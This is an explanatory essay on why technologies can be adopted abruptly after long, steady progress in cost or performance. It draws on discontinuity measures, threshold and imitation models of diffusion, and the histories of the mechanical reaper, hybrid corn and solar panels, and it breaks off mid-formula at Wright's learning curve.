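# Sudden adoption after slow progress: cost thresholds, funding shifts and how to judge whether a breakthrough will be abrupt

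## Four things that can change suddenly: performance, cost, adoption and funding

For most of their history, solar panels were far too expensive for ordinary use. Their first practical use, in 1958, was to power a satellite. The price then fell for decades, from $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, adjusted for inflation, according to Our World in Data's *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* For nearly all of that time, solar supplied a negligible share of the world's electricity, and its share was still only 1.1% in 2015. It reached 8.7% in 2025, according to *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026), an annual survey by the energy think tank Ember, and just over 10% in the first half of 2026, according to pv magazine's *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says* (2026).

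Several other technologies also improved for a long time while few people used them, and were then adopted rapidly. These cases interest forecasters because sudden adoption is easy to mistake for sudden invention. Many of them come from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), in which the research group AI Impacts collected historical trends to help judge whether artificial intelligence was likely to advance in jumps. But at least four things about a technology can change suddenly (performance, cost, adoption and funding), and one can jump while the others change gradually.

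### Performance, cost, adoption and effort

Performance is how well a technology does its job by a stated measure, such as the speed of a plane or the share of sunlight that a panel converts. Cost is the money needed to make or buy one unit. Adoption is how much people use the technology, measured in units or market share. Effort is the money, people and equipment that go into improving the technology, and funding is usually the easiest part to count. The four affect one another only loosely.

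Performance can jump suddenly without a similar jump in adoption. The SS Great Eastern, a nineteenth-century steamship by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Brunel meant it to carry passengers to the Far East, but there was never demand for this, according to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020). The ship ran at a loss for years before its owners sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable. Apparently, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

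Nuclear weapons are a more mixed case, with a jump in performance and funding but no clear change in cost. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. The Manhattan Project, which built them, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Grace found no clear sign that nuclear weapons were a cheaper way to produce an explosion, though the estimates are very uncertain.

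Cost can also drop abruptly by itself. Fulghum and colleagues report that battery costs fell by 20% in 2024 and a further 45% in 2025. Cheaper materials, bigger factories or a price war among manufacturers would be enough to cause such a drop, even if the battery itself didn't change.

Pakistan's uptake of solar power is a recent example of abrupt adoption. Solar's share of the country's electricity rose from 6.6% in 2022 to 18.8% in 2025, and solar generation grew by 75% in 2024 and 85% in 2025. By comparison, world solar generation doubled over the same three years. Fulghum and colleagues point to strong growth in small installations close to the user, including off-grid systems. They mention no advance in the panels, which had been getting cheaper for half a century.

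Effort is harder to isolate, because a surge in it normally changes something else sooner or later. The Second World War offers a fairly clean test. Governments bought weapons because they were at war, not because weapons had become cheap, so any link between production and price must come from production affecting price. Our World in Data describes a study of this period by François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer. Prices fell faster as wartime orders increased production, and the fall slowed again when the war ended and demand shrank. Spending rose abruptly, but its effect on cost was a faster decline for as long as the spending lasted.

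### Linear, exponential and S-shaped growth

Whether a change counts as abrupt depends on the kind of growth people expected. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. An S-curve starts like exponential growth, is steepest in the middle, and levels off as fewer new buyers remain.

In the table below, a technology starts with 1% of its market and grows in each of these ways. The S-curve is the standard one, called logistic, in which the ratio of users to non-users doubles at every step. (If that ratio is r, the share of users is r / (1 + r).)

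| Step | Linear: adds 1 point per step | Exponential: doubles each step | S-curve: ratio of users to non-users doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 3% | 4% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 5% | 16% | 13.9% |
| 6 | 7% | 64% | 39.3% |
| 8 | 9% | impossible | 72.1% |
| 10 | 11% | impossible | 91.2% |

A market share cannot grow exponentially indefinitely, because it would pass 100%. For the first few steps, though, the exponential and the S-curve are almost the same, and nobody could tell them apart in noisy real data. Early figures therefore give little idea of where adoption will level off. The S-curve also includes a burst of growth, even though the same rule generates the numbers throughout. The technology gains 33 points of market share between steps 6 and 8, compared with 3 points between steps 0 and 2.

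### Why steady growth looks like a break

Suppose a technology's market share starts at 0.1% and doubles every three years. Growing tenfold takes a little over three doublings, so the share reaches 1% after about ten years and 10% after another ten. The growth rate is about 26% a year throughout.

On an ordinary chart ten centimetres tall, with 10% at the top, this growth appears as a line that climbs nine millimetres in the first decade and nine centimetres in the second. The growth rate doesn't change around year ten, but almost anyone who looks at the chart will see a technology that did nothing for ten years and then took off, and will want to know what happened. On a logarithmic chart, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the same numbers form a straight line.

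The position of the apparent bend depends on the chart's scale. *Singularity is near* (2005), a blog post on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's book of that name, objects to Kurzweil's talk of a "knee" in the exponential curve, beyond which growth turns explosive. The knee moves when the curve is replotted at another scale, and it always appears near the right-hand edge, so it always seems recent. In the example above, someone who drew the chart in year ten, with 1% at the top, would see a dramatic upturn in the same years that look flat on the chart drawn in year twenty. A reader of the post suggested defining the knee as the point at which growth begins to affect most people's daily lives. That point is worth asking about, but it depends on what people need and what they can pay, so it can't be read off the curve.

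People often misjudge growth when it is plotted on an ordinary scale. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, showed 95 students in Vilnius a chart of invented Covid-19 case numbers for three countries. Half the students saw an ordinary scale and half a logarithmic one. They were asked whether cases in the Czech Republic were more likely to follow the path of Spain's, which had already shot up, or Finland's, where the outbreak was small. With the logarithmic scale 96% chose correctly, compared with 60% with the ordinary scale, where guessing would give about 50%. However, the logarithmic scale made it harder to read off the number of cases on a given day, which 42% did correctly, compared with 86% on the ordinary scale.

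World solar generation grew from 256 terawatt-hours in 2015 to 2,778 in 2025, doubling about every three years. Fulghum and colleagues note that annual growth never fell below 21% in that time. About 57% of the decade's increase came in its last three years, but this is not a sign of acceleration, because steady doubling every three years would have put about 55% there.

### Measuring a jump

If steep charts are poor evidence of a break, there has to be some other test. AI Impacts uses the notion of a discontinuity, which is a jump above the past trend, sized by the number of years of earlier progress it equals. The sum is short:

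discontinuity in years = (progress since the last record ÷ usual progress per year) − years since the last record

Suppose the best machine of some kind scored 600 units five years ago, progress had been two units a year, and a new machine scores 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years and large if it is 100 years or more. Where the past trend is exponential, the same calculation works with percentage growth in place of units.

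Solar generation rose by a record 636 terawatt-hours in 2025, which Fulghum and colleagues describe as the largest increase ever for any source of electricity, apart from coal's rebound after the pandemic. Generation grew by 30% that year, compared with an average of 26.6% a year from 2015 to 2024. At the earlier rate, the same growth would have taken about 1.1 years, so the record year was a discontinuity of about five weeks.

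AI Impacts (2019) does not count progress that only catches up to the expected level as a discontinuity. If a century passes with no progress and then all the progress expected in that century arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero. This matters for reading the historical cases, because a technology that was neglected and then advanced suddenly may not count, even if the change startled people at the time.

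A technology can also jump on one measure without jumping on others. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight, but not clearly ahead in cost-effectiveness. Anyone who claims that an invention was a jump should therefore specify the measure.

The size of a discontinuity also depends on the curve chosen for the earlier trend. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ship sizes to grow exponentially. But the warships that Grace used for comparison had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens so fast that it heads for infinity at a definite date. By that trend, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. A figure like "400 years" therefore rests partly on a judgement about the trend, which is least reliable where data are sparse or noisy. For this reason the researchers label a discontinuity robust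 only if one of them judged it a clear departure from a well-established trend. This test is subjective, but it is hard to see how to avoid that.

A change in the growth rate differs from a discontinuity. The machine in the earlier example scored 600 and was improving by two units a year. If it leaps to 800 and then resumes its old rate, forecasters can still use their old forecasts by moving every date about a century earlier. If it instead starts improving by 20 units a year, the first year brings ten years of progress at the old rate. That is a discontinuity of nine years, too small to count as even moderate. The score still reaches 800 after ten years, but the old forecasts become less accurate every year.

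The land speed record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising by 164 around the arrival of jet-propelled cars. Yet AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years' progress at the average rate since the first record, because the new records came so close together. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43.

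Sharp changes in a trend's rate of progress often coincide with discontinuities. In a quick count by Grace, 15 of 38 trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace warns that this needs checking before anyone relies on it. If it holds up, a discontinuity is a reason to expect further fast progress rather than a return to the old pace.

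World solar output has grown over the past decade with no jump and little change in its growth rate, yet solar's share of Pakistan's electricity nearly tripled in three years. Smooth progress in one quantity can therefore accompany abrupt change in another. When does smooth progress in cost or performance produce abrupt adoption? And what can someone who sees only the abrupt adoption infer about the progress behind it?

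## How a steady fall in cost can produce abrupt adoption

A steady fall in cost produces abrupt adoption when many buyers are waiting for roughly the same price. In the simplest model, each potential buyer has a reservation cost, the highest cost at which that buyer will adopt. One farmer might pay up to $3,000 for a new pump because it would save that much in fuel, while a neighbour with a smaller field would pay only up to $2,000. Everyone in the model is well informed and buys as soon as the cost drops below their limit.

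If c(t) is the cost at time t, and F(c) is the share of buyers whose reservation cost is c or less, then:

share adopting at time t = 1 − F(c(t))

The economic historian Paul David used a model of this kind in 1966 to explain the spread of the mechanical reaper. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2009) compares three other explanations for the slow spread of new products, in which people copy or learn from one another. Young points out that in David's model, adoption is driven by an outside change, usually a falling price. The speed of adoption then depends on how fast the cost falls and how similar the buyers are.

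### A worked example

Suppose a technology starts out costing 100 times what the median buyer would pay, and its cost falls by 15% a year. Reservation costs are lognormal, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve, so a buyer who would pay twice the median is as common as one who would pay half. The standard deviation of those logarithms, σ, measures how much buyers differ. After t years:

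share adopting = Φ((0.1625t − 4.605) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, 4.605 is the natural logarithm of 100, and 0.1625 is the yearly fall in the logarithm of the cost.

| Year | Cost as a multiple of the median reservation cost | Adoption if buyers are alike (σ = 0.25) | Adoption if buyers differ widely (σ = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 19.7 | 0% | 0.1% |
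| 20 | 3.9 | 0% | 9% |
| 24 | 2.0 | 0.2% | 24% |
| 26 | 1.5 | 6% | 35% |
| 28 | 1.1 | 41% | 48% |
| 30 | 0.76 | 86% | 61% |
| 32 | 0.55 | 99% | 72% |
| 40 | 0.15 | 100% | 97% |

When buyers are alike, adoption stays under 1% for about 25 years, while the cost falls by 98%. Adoption then goes from 10% to 90% in about four years. The cost falls by a little under half during those four years, but it also falls by about half in the first four years, when almost nobody buys.

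When buyers differ widely, adoption takes about 16 years to rise from 10% to 90%. It passes 1% after only 14 years, but the last buyers take much longer to arrive. The rise from 10% to 90% lasts as long as the cost takes to fall from the 90th percentile of reservation costs to the 10th. With σ = 0.25, a buyer at the 90th percentile would pay 1.9 times as much as one at the 10th, and a cost declining 15% a year falls by that factor in about four years. With σ = 1.0, the ratio is 13 and the fall takes about 16 years.

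A faster fall in cost shortens the wait and the takeover by the same proportion. If the cost fell by 7.8% a year instead of 15%, every period in the table would be twice as long. Adoption would stay below 1% for about 50 years, then take eight years to go from 10% to 90%. How sudden the takeover looks compared with the wait therefore depends on how alike the buyers are and how far the cost has to fall, not on how fast it falls.

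The example also shows that forecasts based on sales can be misleading. In year 20, with σ = 0.25, only about one buyer in 33 million has adopted, so the product would look like a failure from its sales, yet half the market has it eight years later. Someone who knew the cost trend and what people would pay could predict fairly well when adoption would become widespread, but it's usually easier to find out what people have bought than what they would pay for something they have never used.

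In practice, reservation costs, the most that adopters will pay for a technology, also change. They rise when the old way of doing a job gets more expensive, so a technology can become worth adopting without getting any cheaper.

### The mechanical reaper

Something similar happened with the reaper, a horse-drawn machine for harvesting grain. Obed Hussey patented one in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick in 1834, but American farmers didn't buy them in large numbers until the mid-1850s (Rhodes, *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*, 2016). McCormick sold two in 1840 and 29 in 1843, and the family firm sold more than 5,000 in 1859. The traditional explanation was the Crimean War, which cut off Russian grain and raised the world price of wheat.

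David proposed that most farms had been too small. A reaper cost the same whether it cut 20 acres or 100, but the wages it saved grew with every acre. It was therefore worth buying on farms with more grain than a certain acreage:

threshold acreage = yearly cost of owning a reaper ÷ harvest cost saved per acre

The more grain a farm had, the more its owner could afford to pay for the machine, so reservation cost varied with acreage. *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, a student paper on the reaper's spread in the eastern states, gives David's threshold as about 46 acres at the start of the 1850s. The average farm fell 21 acres short of the threshold in 1849–53, but only 5 acres short over the next four years.

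Farms had grown as wheat production moved to the flat, fertile Midwest. Railway building there had also pushed up wages relative to the price of reapers, which lowered the threshold. David thought the falling threshold was more important than the growth in farm size.

This argument doesn't explain why anyone bought a reaper, since the average farm was too small for one in both periods. The number of buyers depends on how many farms were above the threshold, and so on the whole spread of farm sizes. Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, did this calculation for Ontario, where farmers took up the reaper about a decade after Americans did. Pomfret worked out the threshold from wages, machine prices and the reaper's design, counted the farms above it, and compared the result with the number of reapers in use. The estimates followed the actual path of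 adoption, including its S shape.

Pomfret also found a "critical region" in which changes in wages or farm size that had previously made little difference began to have large effects. The same thing happens around year 26 in the worked example, when the cost reaches the range where most buyers are. But Pomfret disagreed with David about what had brought farmers to that point. In Ontario, improvements in the reaper's design mattered most, followed by the growth of farms, and then wages and machine prices.

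The economist Alan Olmstead raised a more basic objection, that farmers shared machines. In *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870* (1975), he sampled McCormick's sales ledgers and found that 24% of the reapers sold in 1854 and 23% of those sold in 1859 were joint purchases. Owners also cut their neighbours' grain for money. In an 1849 advertisement, McCormick claimed that many buyers had earned back the price of the machine this way in a single year, though he had a commercial interest in saying so.

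If farmers could easily share a reaper, David's explanation based on farm size can't account for a wait of twenty years. If the threshold was 46 acres and the average farm was 21 acres short, the average farm had about 25 acres. Two such farms had 50 acres between them, enough to justify a reaper without any change in wages.

Olmstead's other objection suggests that farmers were waiting for better reapers. As Rhodes recounts, the early machines were crude, heavy and unreliable, and makers spent decades improving them, whereas David had assumed that the reaper didn't improve much between 1833 and the 1870s. Olmstead's explanation fits Pomfret's results for Ontario. Pomfret found no evidence that farmers there shared reapers, but admitted that the case against sharing was far from proven.

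Later evidence on individual buyers also went against David. *Beyond the Threshold* (Olmstead and Rhode, 1995) found a surprisingly large number of small farmers among the early purchasers, and found that local markets and cooperative arrangements for reaping had helped the machine spread quickly. If a farmer can hire a reaper by the acre, it matters less whether the farm has 20 acres or 100. In the worked example, hiring would make buyers more alike, which is a reason to expect faster adoption once the price is low enough. The threshold model may therefore survive Olmstead's objection, but with a price per acre in place of a minimum farm size.

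### Hybrid corn

The other classic study of adoption concerns hybrid corn, which seed producers make by crossing inbred lines. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), the economist Zvi Griliches compared its spread across regions of the United States. He reported that adoption followed an S-curve in almost every region, but the curves differed in when they began, how steep they were and where they levelled off.

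Parts of Iowa and northern Illinois had planted 10% of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach 10% until after 1948. The South lagged because it lacked suitable seed, not because its farmers were stubborn. A hybrid suits a particular climate and length of growing season, so breeders had to develop new ones for each area. Seed companies went first to the places where they could sell the most seed, and good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. However cheap Iowa seed became, it would not have helped Alabama farmers, who needed hybrids suited to Alabama.

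Griliches measured the speed of adoption on a scale where 1.00 means hybrids went from 12% to 88% of the acreage in four years, and 0.5 means they took eight. Iowa and its neighbours were fastest, while parts of the Southeast and the Mississippi Delta were slowest. The difference was mostly due to profit. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn nearly everywhere, which is 7.5 to 10 extra bushels an acre on land that yields 50, but only 3 or 4 on land that yields 20. The gain per farm was larger still where farms also had more acres of corn.

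The places where adoption stopped fit the threshold model well. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt, but they had levelled off at 30 to 60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota. The seed was profitable there only on better or irrigated land, so many farmers never reached their threshold.

The slopes are harder to explain with thresholds alone. Farmers doubted that hybrids were any good, and almost none planted their whole crop with them at first. Griliches argued that a bigger gain gives people a stronger reason to switch and takes less time to notice. Profit is still the main cause in this account, but people also need time to learn, which the simple model leaves out.

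Griliches also tried and failed to explain the differences between states by farmers' standard of living. But he admitted that the effects of poor farmers and poor corn land were very hard to separate because the two were so often found together.

Sutch's *Adoption of Hybrid Corn* gives a rival account, crediting the droughts of 1934 and especially 1936 with bringing in the later adopters, and the improved varieties that followed with keeping adoption going. Griliches's original 1957 article fitted logistic curves that accounted for at least 98% of the variation in the data, according to AcaWiki's *Hybrid corn*. The S-curve therefore describes adoption very well, but it would fit just as well if drought had been the cause, so the fit doesn't show which account is right.

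### Imitation

Adoption can also follow an S-curve when neither the cost nor the product changes at all. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed a model in which people adopt either on their own initiative or because others have done so. If A is the share of eventual buyers who have already adopted, its rate of growth is:

dA/dt = (p + qA)(1 − A)

The second bracket is the share who haven't bought yet. The first is the rate at which those people are buying. It consists of p, the innovation coefficient, which covers advertising and other outside influences, and qA, the effect of existing users. The imitation coefficient q measures how strong that effect is. Starting with no adopters, the solution is:

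A(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

With p = 0.01 and q = 0.5 per year, people who haven't adopted do so at a rate of 1% a year at first. Once half the market has adopted, the rate among the rest is 26% a year, because there are more users to copy. Adoption passes 10% in the fourth year, grows fastest in the eighth, and passes 90% after about twelve years.

The curve is S-shaped only if q is larger than p, according to *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?* (Bunea, Della Posta and colleagues, 2019). Otherwise growth is fastest at the start and slows from then on. If p is zero, the model becomes the ordinary logistic curve, but it then doesn't explain why the first adopter adopts.

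A model with imitation alone sometimes fits real data very well. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (Callau-Boix, Toral and Colet, 2026) fitted both versions to records of more than 100,000 home solar installations in Catalonia. The estimate of p was indistinguishable from zero, so the simpler logistic model was enough, and the paper concluded that imitation was a primary driver of adoption. Surveys elsewhere make this plausible. In one from Texas, which the paper cites, contact with neighbours who had panels shortened the time people took to decide. But the good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, for reasons explained below.

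### Increasing returns

In the Bass model, existing users persuade others to buy, but the product stays the same. With increasing returns, adoption makes the product a better deal. Adoption may lower the cost, because manufacturers learn from producing more, or raise the value, as when a telephone becomes more useful because more people have one.

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how a market can tip towards one of two competing technologies when each sale makes a technology more valuable to later buyers. Suppose half of all buyers value technology A 10 points more than B, and the other half value B 10 points more than A. They arrive in random order, and each sale of a technology adds one point to its value for every later buyer. At first, buyers pick their favourite. But once one technology leads by more than 10 sales, buyers who would otherwise prefer its rival choose it too,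 and the lead can only grow. Random arrivals will eventually produce such a lead, so one technology takes the whole market. Which one wins depends on luck, and it need not be the better of the two.

Increasing returns can also turn a steep S-curve into a true jump. Suppose, in the worked example, that every buyer's reservation cost rises as adoption rises, and let k be the total rise in its logarithm when everyone has adopted. If enough buyers have reservation costs close to the current cost, one extra percentage point of adoption brings in more than one further point, and adoption keeps rising even if the cost stops falling. This can happen only if k is greater than about 2.5σ, so a jump happens much more easily when buyers are similar than when they vary widely. Universal adoption must raise what people would pay by at least 87% if σ = 0.25, and multiply it by more than 12 if σ = 1.0.

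Adoption driven by feedback can also stall halfway. Young gives an example in which each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must adopt before they will. In one population, the average threshold is half and thresholds vary widely. In another, the average is a tenth and thresholds vary less. In both, about 16% of people will adopt before anyone else has. Adoption stops at half in the first population but reaches nearly everyone in the second. The economist Thomas Schelling had already found in the 1970s that adoption in such groups can settle at any of several levels, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*.

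Solar adoption can reinforce itself. Households that install panels buy less electricity from the grid, so the power company has to spread its fixed costs over fewer sales. It raises its price, which makes panels more attractive to the remaining customers. Sun, Tong and Feng (2018) modelled this "death spiral" in *On the Dynamics of Distributed Energy Adoption*. In their model, if customers pay only for the electricity they use, the spiral always occurs once the company's fixed costs are high enough. A suitable monthly connection charge prevents it, because households with panels still pay towards the grid. Using market data for New York City, they found that the tariff there left a comfortable margin of safety against the spiral.

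### Why the curve does not reveal the cause

Thresholds, imitation and increasing returns all produce S-curves. If each buyer has a highest cost they will accept, adoption is fastest when the cost falls through the middle of the range of those limits, where buyers are most common. With imitation, adoption starts slowly because there are few users to copy, and slows again once few non-users are left. Increasing returns work much like imitation, except that early users attract later ones by making the product better or cheaper rather than by telling others about it.

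The threshold model and pure imitation can both produce the same logistic curve. The threshold model does so if the cost falls by a constant percentage each year and reservation costs follow the log-logistic distribution, which looks much like the lognormal one. In Catalonia, the fitted imitation coefficient was 1.46 a year, so adoption takes about three years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. Buyers who were not influenced by their neighbours would produce the same curve if the cost were falling by 15% a year and a buyer near the top of the range would pay 1.6 times as much as one near the bottom.

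The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that most members of a group can do the same thing without most of them sharing a motive, because the outcome also depends on how they affect each other.

Mistaking the cause of a plateau in adoption can ruin a forecast. Bunea and colleagues describe an earlier study that fitted a version of the Bass model to solar installations up to 2006 and concluded that the markets in Japan, the Netherlands and the UK were already mature. From 2007 onwards, installations grew dramatically in all three. The earlier curves had levelled off under policies that later changed.

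The shape of the adoption curve sometimes helps identify what is driving adoption. Young shows that under simple contagion, where people adopt after contact with a user, adoption can't speed up once half the population has adopted, however much people differ. If it is still accelerating at 60%, some other mechanism must be involved. If people learn from the results of earlier users, adoption normally slows down at the beginning, before the evidence builds up. But Young notes that when a falling price drives adoption, not much can be said about the curve's shape without knowing the price path and the spread of reservation costs. Callau-Boix and colleagues applied Young's tests to the Catalan data and found no clear sign of the other social mechanisms. Those tests don't cover thresholds driven by price, so the result doesn't rule out such thresholds.

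Better evidence has to come from outside the adoption curve. Records of who bought first are especially useful because a threshold model predicts which buyers will adopt earliest. This is why the small farmers in McCormick's ledgers counted against David's explanation. Another option is to compare places where the same product is worth different amounts, as Griliches did. Estimating the threshold separately and then using it to predict adoption, as Pomfret did for Ontario, also helps because the prediction could have been wrong.

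Price changes unrelated to past adoption, such as a sudden tax or subsidy, can also separate the mechanisms. If sales stop the month after a subsidy ends, cost was probably holding people back, since there are just as many neighbours to copy as before.

The cleanest evidence comes from experiments. In 2014 researchers gave all 4,494 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology access to the digital currency Bitcoin, but delayed access for some of the likely early adopters until many of their peers had it. According to *Seeding the S-Curve?*, the delayed students were more likely to reject it, apparently because being early was part of their identity. A simple imitation model would predict the opposite, and no adoption curve could have revealed this effect.

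### When adoption stalls or reverses

*Beyond Leaders and Laggards* (Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by Frank Geels and Martina Ayoub, who argue that a "tipping point" can set off resistance as well as further growth. People who write about energy and climate often use the term for the point after which adoption feeds on itself and can't be stopped. But in the UK and Germany, public arguments over cost and changes in policy slowed the adoption of solar power after it had passed what looked like a tipping point.

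Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues studied off-grid Bedouin communities in southern Israel, where solar panels provide basic access to electricity. They grouped the communities by how adoption had changed over time. A substantial proportion were classed as slowing or declining, and hardly any had started late and then leapt ahead. However, the researchers measured each community against the regional average, so some "declining" communities may have fallen behind the others without losing any panels.

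Bunea and colleagues found stop-and-go growth on a much larger scale. Across 26 countries between 1992 and 2016, most solar adoption came in bursts after 2006, and in at least some countries almost nobody bought panels once a burst was over. They attribute the bursts to government incentives. The evidence is mainly that the timing of the two matches, but the pattern is what the threshold model predicts. A subsidy immediately cuts the cost to buyers, so everyone whose reservation cost lies between the old cost and the new one buys within a short time. When the subsidy ends, the cost jumps back above what the remaining buyers will pay, and sales nearly stop until the unsubsidised cost falls to that level.

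Sales can stop in this way without the number of users falling, because a household that already has panels has little reason to take them down. Adoption is easier to reverse when people have to keep paying for a product. A farmer who buys seed every spring can go back to the old variety the year after a price rise.

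## How solar panels became cheap

Early buyers of solar panels probably helped bring the cost down for later ones, so solar power doesn't quite fit the threshold model, in which the cost falls on its own while buyers wait. Even when solar power was very expensive, there was nearly always somebody who needed a little electricity in a place that was hard to supply and would pay a great deal for it.

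### Satellites, buoys and calculators

Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, made the first silicon solar cell in 1954. It turned about 4% of the sunlight that hit it into electricity, according to the essay *Modularity and niche markets*. A watt of capacity, enough cells to produce one watt in full sunlight, cost $256 in 1956. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) calculates that this is about $1,910 in 2013 dollars.

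The US Navy put solar cells on its Vanguard I satellite in 1958 because they were 40% lighter than batteries and it expected them to last longer. The cells ran the satellite's radio for six years. *Modularity and niche markets* gives the 1958 price as $1,000 a watt. Between 1958 and 1972, the US space programme spent $150 million on cells for roughly 1,000 spacecraft. Even at $100 a watt, that would have bought only 1.5 megawatts, about eighteen months' output from a typical factory in 1980.

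Solar panels were sold mostly for satellites in 1974, when uses on the ground made up 4% of sales. By 1979 that share had risen to 64%, according to Nemet (2005), in *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model*. The average price fell by a factor of three between 1975 and 1979, partly because manufacturers were selling a lower-quality product. A satellite panel had to fit into a rocket and run for 20 years without repair, whereas a mid-1970s panel for use on the ground lasted between six months and two years. For ground panels, manufacturers could use the whole silicon wafer, including its poorer edges, and replace an expensive optical finish with a chemical polish. Satellite owners were also willing to pay more, and in 1974 they paid 2.5 times as much per watt as other customers.

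The US government also bought panels for use on the ground, in what was probably the first programme of its kind. It bought them in five blocks, each with a price fixed in advance and a tougher specification than the last, so manufacturers had a guaranteed customer but still had to improve. These purchases made up 17% of the world total from 1976 to 1981, according to *How solar energy became cheap*, Hacker's summary of the book of the same name by energy researcher Gregory Nemet.

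In 1981 the government cut its budget for solar research by 90%. The industry survived by selling to customers who had no convenient alternative, such as owners of telephone relay stations and offshore oil rigs, and to makers of calculators, radios and toys. Most of these uses needed a cell about the size of a postage stamp, producing less than a watt. A coal plant can't be scaled down to run a calculator, so coal had no such market to start in. Solar companies could sell tiny amounts of power at very high prices and use the income to improve production, which made the cells cheap enough for more customers.

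### Rooftops in Japan and Germany, factories in China

Ordinary households were a much bigger market, but they already had electricity and would pay far less. In 1994 Japan began to refund part of the cost of rooftop panels. The rebate was 50% until 1996 and 30% from 1997 to 1999, then became a fixed sum per watt that shrank over time. Households could sell spare power to the grid. By 2000 Japan was the world's largest solar market, and Hacker reports that the price fell by more than two-thirds during the programme.

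Germany's Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000 guaranteed panel owners a fixed price, called a feed-in tariff, for every unit of solar electricity they supplied to the grid. The country committed more than €200 billion to over 30 gigawatts of panels. That is roughly €7 a watt, though the payments were for electricity supplied over many years and had to cover installation as well as panels. The law supported half of the world's installations from 2004 to 2010.

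German demand for solar panels funded factories in other countries. German engineering firms were selling complete production lines by 2004, and Chinese entrepreneurs used such equipment to expand manufacturing quickly. China's output grew more than 500-fold in 17 years, reaching 70% of world production by 2017. Cheap labour was an advantage at first, but it mattered less as machines took over the work. Competition was fierce and margins were thin. No Chinese firm ever held more than 10% of the market, whereas the Japanese company Sharp once held about 28%.

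After the financial crisis of 2008, demand weakened and several firms failed. The China Development Bank then offered manufacturers $30 billion in credit, and China introduced its own feed-in tariff. From 2000 to 2012, the world market grew more than 30-fold and the price of panels fell by 84%.

*Solar Panel Prices 2026* (Fazal, 2026) reports that in September 2026 panels cost as little as $0.11 a watt in China, compared with $0.14 to $0.25 in India and $0.30 in the United States.

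Nemet argues that solar panels could have become cheap much sooner. He counts about 35 years in which governments and companies did little with the technology (Hear This Idea podcast, *Greg Nemet on Technological Change and How Solar Became Cheap*). These were the years from 1958 to the 1973 oil crisis, about fifteen years following the American cuts of 1981, and about five years following the financial crisis. He thinks a steadier effort could have avoided losing perhaps half of that time, but whether he is right depends on why the cost fell.

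### Efficiency doubled while cost fell 27-fold

It is tempting to assume that solar panels got cheap because scientists made them much better at converting sunlight. Their efficiency did improve, but not by nearly enough. The table shows estimates for typical panels from Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*. (A module is a finished panel, made of cells, which manufacturers cut from thin slices of silicon called wafers.)

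| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module cost per watt, in 2015 dollars | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.08 |
| Module efficiency | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Output of a typical factory, per year | 1 MW | 13.3 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Price of silicon per kilogram, in 2015 dollars | $126 | $36 | $26 |
| Wafer thickness | 0.5 mm | 0.3 mm | 0.18 mm |
| Share of silicon that ends up in wafers | 20% | 36% | 45% |
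| Share of production that passes inspection | 75% | 86% | 95% |

Panel efficiency rose by a factor of 1.9 between 1980 and 2012, while the cost per watt fell by a factor of 27. If only efficiency had changed, a watt would still have cost about $15 in 2012.

The rest came from many improvements, few of them dramatic, whose effects multiplied. The silicon in a panel is one example. Thinner wafers and less factory waste cut the silicon needed per square centimetre of wafer by a factor of 6.25, and the price of silicon fell by a factor of 4.8. The efficiency gain meant 1.9 times as much power from the same area, and better quality control reduced rejects, which contributed another factor of 1.27. Together these make a factor of about 73, close to the actual fall in silicon cost from $10.88 a watt to $0.14.

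A forecaster who watched only efficiency would therefore have missed nearly everything that mattered to buyers. Efficiency also has a physical limit and changes slowly, so a chart of it gives little sign of sudden change.

### The learning curve

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. The same pattern, known as the learning curve or Wright's law, fits many other products. If x is cumulative production, meaning everything made so far, then the cost of a unit is:

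c(x) = c₀(x/x₀)^(−b)

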